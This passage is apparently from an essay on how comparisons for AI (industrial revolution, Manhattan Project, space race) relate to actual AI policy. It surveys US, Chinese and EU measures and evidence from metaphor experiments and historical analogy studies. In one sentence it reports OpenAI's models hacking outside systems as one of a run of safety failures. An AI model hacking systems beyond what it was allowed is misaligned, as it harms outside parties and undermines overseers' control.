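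Ding tests this on three periods. During the first Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and repair machines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, a new industry based on science, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It didn't, and Ding points out that the United States trained more software engineers and used computers more widely. In a statistical analysis, he also found that countries with stronger software education adopted computers faster.

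The cases are good evidence that leading in one high-profile industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that diffusion made the difference. The United States of 1900 also had a huge domestic market, a fast-growing population and plenty of coal and oil. Japan's growth slowed after its stock and property bubble burst, and its population was aging. The United States also led in inventing computers and software, so the Japanese case doesn't clearly separate the effects of invention from those of diffusion. Three cases are also a small sample, only one more than the two revolutions on which forecasts of explosive growth depend.

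Ding's theory also concerns leadership that develops over decades. If automated research makes a small lead decisive, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a country might win before AI had changed any country's factories. An official who accepts Ding's account of history still has to judge whether the competition over AI will last that long.

The theory doesn't clearly favor China, either. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding found that China ranked around 14th in the world on measures of innovation but around 47th on measures of how well technology spreads. AI Plus could be read as an attempt to correct this weakness. A fair test of its success would count trained engineers and redesigned workplaces, which the 70% target doesn't measure.

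### America's AI Action Plan

Three of President Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", and compares the contest with other countries to the space race. It gives no date for any of this, but its recommendations are for the near term.

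The advisers describe an industrial revolution of new materials, medicines and sources of energy, but don't mention the workers whose wages stagnated for decades during the original one. They wrote that AI would help Americans by "complementing their work—not replacing it", and their measures for workers are modest: training in AI, tax-free repayment of training costs, trials of rapid retraining, and a research center to track AI's effects on jobs. Most of the economists in the 2025–2026 growth survey would have approved of the retraining. But an official who took the comparison seriously would also have planned for a long period of stagnant wages despite growing output.

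The space race is an odd model for different reasons. It had a fixed goal, reaching the Moon, and the government paid for the rockets. The advisers wrote that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards, which sounds more like the competition between computer operating systems. They left building AI to private companies and recommended faster permits for data centers, a search for regulations to repeal, and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws.

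The plan's view of adoption is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The White House identified the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and fields such as healthcare. It recommended a "try-first" culture and places where companies could test AI under a regulator's supervision. But Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the slowness is justified, as with the faulty sepsis tool, while Trump's advisers attribute much of it to distrust, misunderstanding and complicated rules.

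The advisers also warned in the plan that advanced AI might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons. They recommended government tests of leading models, checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, and tighter chip export controls. They also proposed ways for companies to share information about AI security threats and for officials to respond when AI systems fail, which is resilience in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. No one could have predicted half of these measures from the White House's comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution alone.

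Most of the proposals in Trump's AI plan were recommendations to federal agencies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the key ones were "just that — proposals", though Trump signed three executive orders at the same time to carry some of them out. In December 2025 he signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. A later White House framework would have Congress override those laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

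### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. The White House's announcement from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), describes the program as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" and doesn't mention the bomb.

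Neither comparison fits very well. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people in secret to make one kind of weapon, and Apollo spent a noticeable share of the federal budget to reach one destination. The order for the Genesis Mission has no single goal and provides no new money. It gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to find computers, 120 days to choose the first data and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories. He had 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge, "subject to available appropriations", which Congress decides.

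The order also differs from the government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI that some Americans have proposed. The order's main purpose is to use AI on problems such as fusion, new materials and drugs. It rests on a forecast that AI will speed up science within a few years. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the Energy Department hoped to double research productivity. Trump named losing a race for technological dominance as the danger.

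Companies joined as partners from the start. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 of them attended the first official meeting in December. The order requires strict vetting of outside researchers and protection of classified data, as a wartime bomb project would, but the Energy Department's laboratories, some of which grew out of the Manhattan Project, already worked under such rules.

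### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's strongest statement on AI safety came ten months later, in a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord does not compare AI to anything in particular. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general. Trump likened the accord itself to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

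The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to some with Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
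| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These measures look most like the rules for company accounts. A publicly traded company has to hire outside auditors, and independent directors have to oversee the audit. Congress tightened those rules in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Accountants check a company's books against detailed public standards, and a company that cheats can end up in court. The accord's promises, however, are voluntary, and the AI companies will hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

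The accord's main forecast is that companies will find and fix dangerous behavior if someone checks their work. That may be true when the cause is carelessness. Checks help less if the problem is competition, as Hendrycks argues in his work on natural selection, because a company can pass its audit and still race its rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

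### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of December 4, 2026.

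Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies need approval for a new medicine. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in several ways, but it is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended, and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow.

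The evaluators have a close precedent in the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each operating nuclear plant. These inspectors can walk into the control room without waiting for the owner's report. An evaluator inside an AI company could likewise see a model before its release, the stage at which the EU's rules are weakest. Limits on the growth of capabilities have no equivalent in the regulation of drugs, products or power plants. They make sense mainly to people who think AI could improve faster than people can check it.

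That makes the draft's timetable its weakest point, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures wouldn't begin until July 2028. Jurkovic's median forecast for superintelligence, one of the earliest discussed above, is early 2028. An 18-month preparation period is probably too long unless AI progresses slowly, and in that case limits on its speed are less urgent. A supporter could fairly reply that a new agency needs time to hire competent evaluators, and that a median forecast leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

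### How far the comparisons explain the policies

The American documents are mostly evidence against the idea that comparisons determine policy. If that idea were right, the measures should change when the comparison changes and stay roughly the same when it doesn't. On the day Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the White House compared it to both a secret weapons program and a public voyage to the Moon, but the Energy Secretary's instructions were the same under both descriptions.

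Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, hours after promising not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. To most researchers, the new name would suggest a far more alarming forecast. But the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Agencies could still buy the same chatbots as before.

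Policies have also changed while the comparisons stayed the same. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to its most alarming run of AI safety failures, which included OpenAI's models hacking outside systems. Yet Trump's language that day was as optimistic as in the Action Plan. The incidents can't fully explain the change in policy, because in June, before the hacking became known, he had signed an order that led to a voluntary government review of advanced models. That review was hard to judge from outside. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking the White House in September to publish the review's framework.

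Elections have mattered at least as much as the choice of comparison. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although AI had not become less powerful. In Europe, companies and member states obtained delays to the EU's AI rules without anyone arguing that hiring software was unlike a medical device.

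Governments that compare AI to different things have also arrived at similar measures. China's State Council wrote of productive forces and Trump's advisers of a space race, but both plans promote open models, worker training, shared scientific data and places where companies can experiment with AI. Both governments want growth, and both countries have large companies that are slow to change. These shared circumstances explain the overlap better than the comparisons do.

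Much of the rest may come from the powers and habits of the institutions involved. The EU based the AI Act and its later amendments largely on Article 114 of its founding treaties, which lets it write common rules for its internal market. It has used that power for decades to regulate products, and it has no army or large research budget for a Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, so it was natural for an order about those laboratories to mention it. China put its economic planning agency in charge of coordinating AI Plus, which has numerical targets.

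A comparison can still affect policy once lawmakers build it into a law's definitions, because it then helps determine which cases the law covers, as with the EU's exclusion for research before release. Later officials then work within the comparison. In 2026, for example, the EU adjusted its product rules without asking whether AI is a product. A phrase in a preamble or a speech has no such force. It may still win support for a policy that officials chose for other reasons, but the documents alone can't show whether it did.

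The table lists the six measures. Where a document doesn't explicitly compare AI to something else, the second column gives the existing kind of regulation that the document most resembles.

| Document | Comparison | Assumed timing | Main risk | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Resembles product safety law, with a term from banking | Slow enough to phase in duties from 2025 to 2028 | Harm to health, safety and rights, plus systemic risk from the most advanced models | Bans, checks before sale, and tests for models above 10²⁵ operations |
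| China's AI Plus (2025) | The internet, and a new stage of production | 70% penetration by 2027, 90% by 2030, a new economy by 2035 | Unreliable or biased systems, and lost jobs | Adoption targets, training, trial sites and public purchasing |
| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Industrial revolution, information revolution, renaissance and space race | Near term, with no date | Losing the race, and misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | Deregulation, data centers, model tests and export controls |
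| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Manhattan Project, and Apollo in the announcement | First demonstration within 270 days | Losing technological dominance | A government platform for AI in science |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Resembles company auditing | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | Unsafe models that companies fail to catch | Voluntary safety teams, outside auditors and board reviews |
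| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, 2026) | Resembles nuclear plant inspection | Most measures start after 18 months | Models that cause unintended harm or improve too fast to check | Evaluators inside companies, liability and possible limits on capability growth |

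## Whether comparisons change opinions and decisions

When a president compares an AI program to the Manhattan Project, the comparison may have shaped the program, or a speechwriter may have added it afterwards. Published documents rarely show which. Psychologists can test whether comparisons change opinions by giving people the same facts with different comparisons. Historians can search decision-makers' private papers for signs that a comparison influenced a decision. Researchers have done both for other subjects, mainly crime and war, but there is little evidence of either kind about AI.

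### Maas's survey of 55 analogies

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 analogies for AI and the policy questions each one raises. The analogies describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a parrot), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave), what they use it for (a judge, a weapon) or what it does to society (a pollutant). Someone who thinks of AI as a judge will ask about bias and due process, while someone who sees a weapon will ask who else can get it.

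Maas argues that comparisons influence a technology at five stages, but his evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Stage | One of Maas's examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987 | Historical record |
| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code to legal texts helped lawyers study it | Scholars' conjecture |
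| Getting onto the political agenda | Accounts of gruesome injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but worked less well against "killer robots" | Scholars' conjecture |
| Choosing a policy | People favored different remedies for crime when it was called a beast or a virus | A disputed experiment |
| Laws and court rulings | US courts in the mid-2000s treated search engines like newspaper editors in censorship cases | Court rulings |

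Even in the documented cases, other causes may have contributed. Soviet officials attacked the study of thinking machines as part of an anti-American campaign, so politics may have hurt the research as much as the comparison did. Maas also says the US military came to treat "cyberspace" as a place to fight, like land or sea, and credits this idea with helping to create US Cyber Command. But foreign hackers would have given the military a reason to create it anyway.

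The court rulings are stronger evidence because judges have to explain their reasoning, and an analogy can determine which law applies. A 1996 US law protects websites from liability for what their users post. When a chatbot gives false information, its maker may get some of that protection if judges decide that the chatbot is like a search engine, but probably won't if they decide that it writes its own material. An AI company's lawyers therefore have a reason to favor the search engine comparison whether or not they find it accurate, but the comparison could still change the outcome of a case.

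### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that a comparison can change opinions is an experiment about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two California universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest read that it was "a virus infecting" the city. One later verb also matched the metaphor, but the crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Those who read the beast version were more likely than the others to suggest enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, and less likely to suggest social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

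In a second experiment, a single metaphorical word produced a similar difference. The effect disappeared when people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a neutral report. In a later experiment, people chose a subject to investigate, and the effect disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

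Others have had trouble reproducing the result. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, which added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". None found an effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved toward enforcement whichever version they read. If the same holds for AI, an article about AI-assisted attacks might raise support for regulation whether it compares AI to a weapon or to ordinary software.

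The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015). The dispute depended on how to classify neighborhood watch programs, one of the five policies that people could choose. In 2011 people had rated these programs as slightly closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that option, they found a small effect both in a new experiment of their own and in the largest of the four earlier experiments. Under the old classification, the combined data showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. They then ran another experiment without the disputed option, in which people chose between more street patrols and better education.

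The table gives the share of people who favored enforcement.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 points |
| 2014, largest experiment, leaving out the neutral version | 697 | 53% | 55% | −2 points |
| 2015, new and earlier data, reclassified | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
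| 2015, two policies only | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 points |

The last row is the best evidence for the original claim, since it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies neighborhood watch. But the effect it shows is less than half the size of the first, and only just reached statistical significance. The 2015 experiment also contradicts the most striking claim of 2011, that one metaphor could matter more than the difference between political parties. Republicans were 22 points more likely than Democrats to choose enforcement, almost three times the effect of the metaphor.

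A German version of the study did little to settle the question. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication. However, they left out the quarter of answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform, and used a test that looked for an effect in only one direction. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

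These experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% requires about 1,600 people in each group, and none of the experiments in the table had half that many. The evidence is consistent with no effect or with one of several percentage points. A shift of that size could decide a close referendum, but it is far too small to explain why one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%.

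Writers on AI often treat the effect as better established than it is. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), which classifies 49 kinds of metaphor for use in AI policy debates, cites a 2013 follow-up by the same two psychologists as evidence that metaphors can overcome fixed political biases. Their 2011 data suggest otherwise. Democrats and independents gave answers that matched the metaphor they had read 63% of the time, but Republicans did so 49% of the time, about what chance would produce.

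### Experiments that change how AI is described

Very few experiments have varied the description of AI and then measured support for regulating it. The closest ones measure how people feel about a particular system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) presented an AI agent as something like a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler, and studied how this changed people's experience of it. People preferred agents whose metaphors suggested less competence, perhaps because they expected less of them. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 1,530 American adults respond to a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "The system", and measured how human it seemed and how much people trusted it.

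Someone can trust a chatbot and still want strict laws for the company that makes it, so these experiments are little help with policy. In a direct test, researchers would give five groups the same facts about AI, but compare it to something different for each: electricity, a new species, nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution or, for one group, nothing. They would then ask each group for a forecast and a preferred policy. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 8,000 people in total. Even then, the result might not apply to officials, who have usually heard many rival comparisons and have lobbyists and budgets to consider.

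### The metaphors Americans choose

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the public's own metaphors for AI. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and then answered questions about trusting and using AI. After removing answers that chatbots seemed to have written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

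The most common groups compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant or a robot (8% each). None of the 20 groups compared it to electricity or a nuclear weapon. About 2% of people chose an animal, and another 2% chose some other form of life. Most people evidently don't think first of the comparisons that dominate expert debate.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by 34%, as more people called it a friend, teacher or assistant and fewer called it a computer or search engine. Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to score how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem. Warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%.

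People's metaphors for AI were related to their attitudes toward it, though not strongly. Age, gender, race, survey date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphor a person chose, out of 20, explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence a further 6%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 2% and 5%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and the 57 people who called it a thief trusted it less.

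This correlation can't show whether metaphors change trust. An illustrator who calls AI a thief and doesn't trust it may have become suspicious after reading the word in a newspaper. Or she may already have distrusted AI and picked a word to match. She may also have found a copy of her own drawings online, which gave her both the word and the distrust. Her survey answers would be the same in all three cases. Assigning metaphors to people at random would test whether the metaphors themselves change trust.

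Twelve months of data don't solve the problem either, because the researchers surveyed different people each month. Cheng and colleagues say they can't infer causes, and suggest following the same people over time. It would be better evidence if people came to trust AI more only after they began calling it a friend, though a good experience with a chatbot could still explain both changes. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of such research from Making Science Public, nevertheless presents the correlation as evidence of how metaphors can be used to manipulate trust.

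### Khong's test for historical analogies

Leaders can't be assigned an analogy at random, so historians' methods are better for studying them. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked why the United States bombed North Vietnam and sent large numbers of ground troops to the South in 1965. American officials often compared Vietnam to earlier conflicts, above all the Korean War. Sceptics suspected that leaders first decide what to do and then pick a historical event to justify it.

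To address this, Khong worked out what each analogy would lead someone to do and compared that with the options the leader had. In July 1965, President Johnson's options ranged from withdrawal to putting the whole country on a war footing. He gave his commanders the troops they wanted but did not call up the reserves. Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, was a reason to fight but no guide to how hard. Korea was also a reason to fight, but with restraint, because China had entered that war as American troops advanced toward its border. Korea therefore helps explain both why Johnson chose to fight and why he limited the war.

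Khong also read declassified records and interviewed former officials. He found that officials had used the Korean analogy in private meetings, which suggests it wasn't only for persuading the public. George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memo on how Vietnam differed from Korea. He preferred to compare Vietnam with France's defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and he argued for withdrawal.

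This is good evidence but not proof. Advisers need to persuade presidents, so they have reasons to use a convenient analogy even in private. Anyone who feared a war with China would have wanted restraint anyway, though much of that fear came from the Korean War.

The same approach could work for AI policy. The last row of this table goes a step beyond Khong's own test.

| Question | Sign that the comparison guided the decision | Sign that it only justified the decision |
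|---|---|---|
| When did it appear? | In papers written before the decision | First in the announcement |
| Who heard it? | Colleagues in private | Only the public |
| Which options does it favor? | The chosen one over the others considered | Several of them equally |
| What happened when critics attacked it? | Officials defended it or reconsidered the policy | They dropped it and kept the policy |

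The Genesis Mission does badly on the third question, since the White House compared it to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo without changing the mission's instructions. The deterrence plan in "Superintelligence Strategy" does badly on the fourth, because its defenders kept the plan after calling the nuclear parallel a teaching aid. This suggests that they had other reasons for the plan, though it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

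It is harder to tell whether a comparison with uranium shaped US chip controls. The early rules allowed the renting of chips in foreign data centers, which officials could easily have overlooked if they were thinking of uranium. But US export law had traditionally covered goods rather than rented computing, so officials might have left the same gap without thinking of uranium. Their memos from 2022 might show which explanation is right.

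Historians may have to wait for such records. Khong's book came out 27 years after Johnson's decision. Lawsuits sometimes release private messages sooner. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made public an email from May 2015 in which Sam Altman asked him whether the startup investor Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison was private and came before the decision, so it passes the first two parts of the test. But Altman proposed a nonprofit in the same email, and when OpenAI launched that December, it encouraged its researchers to publish their work. A comparison with a secret government program can't explain those choices.
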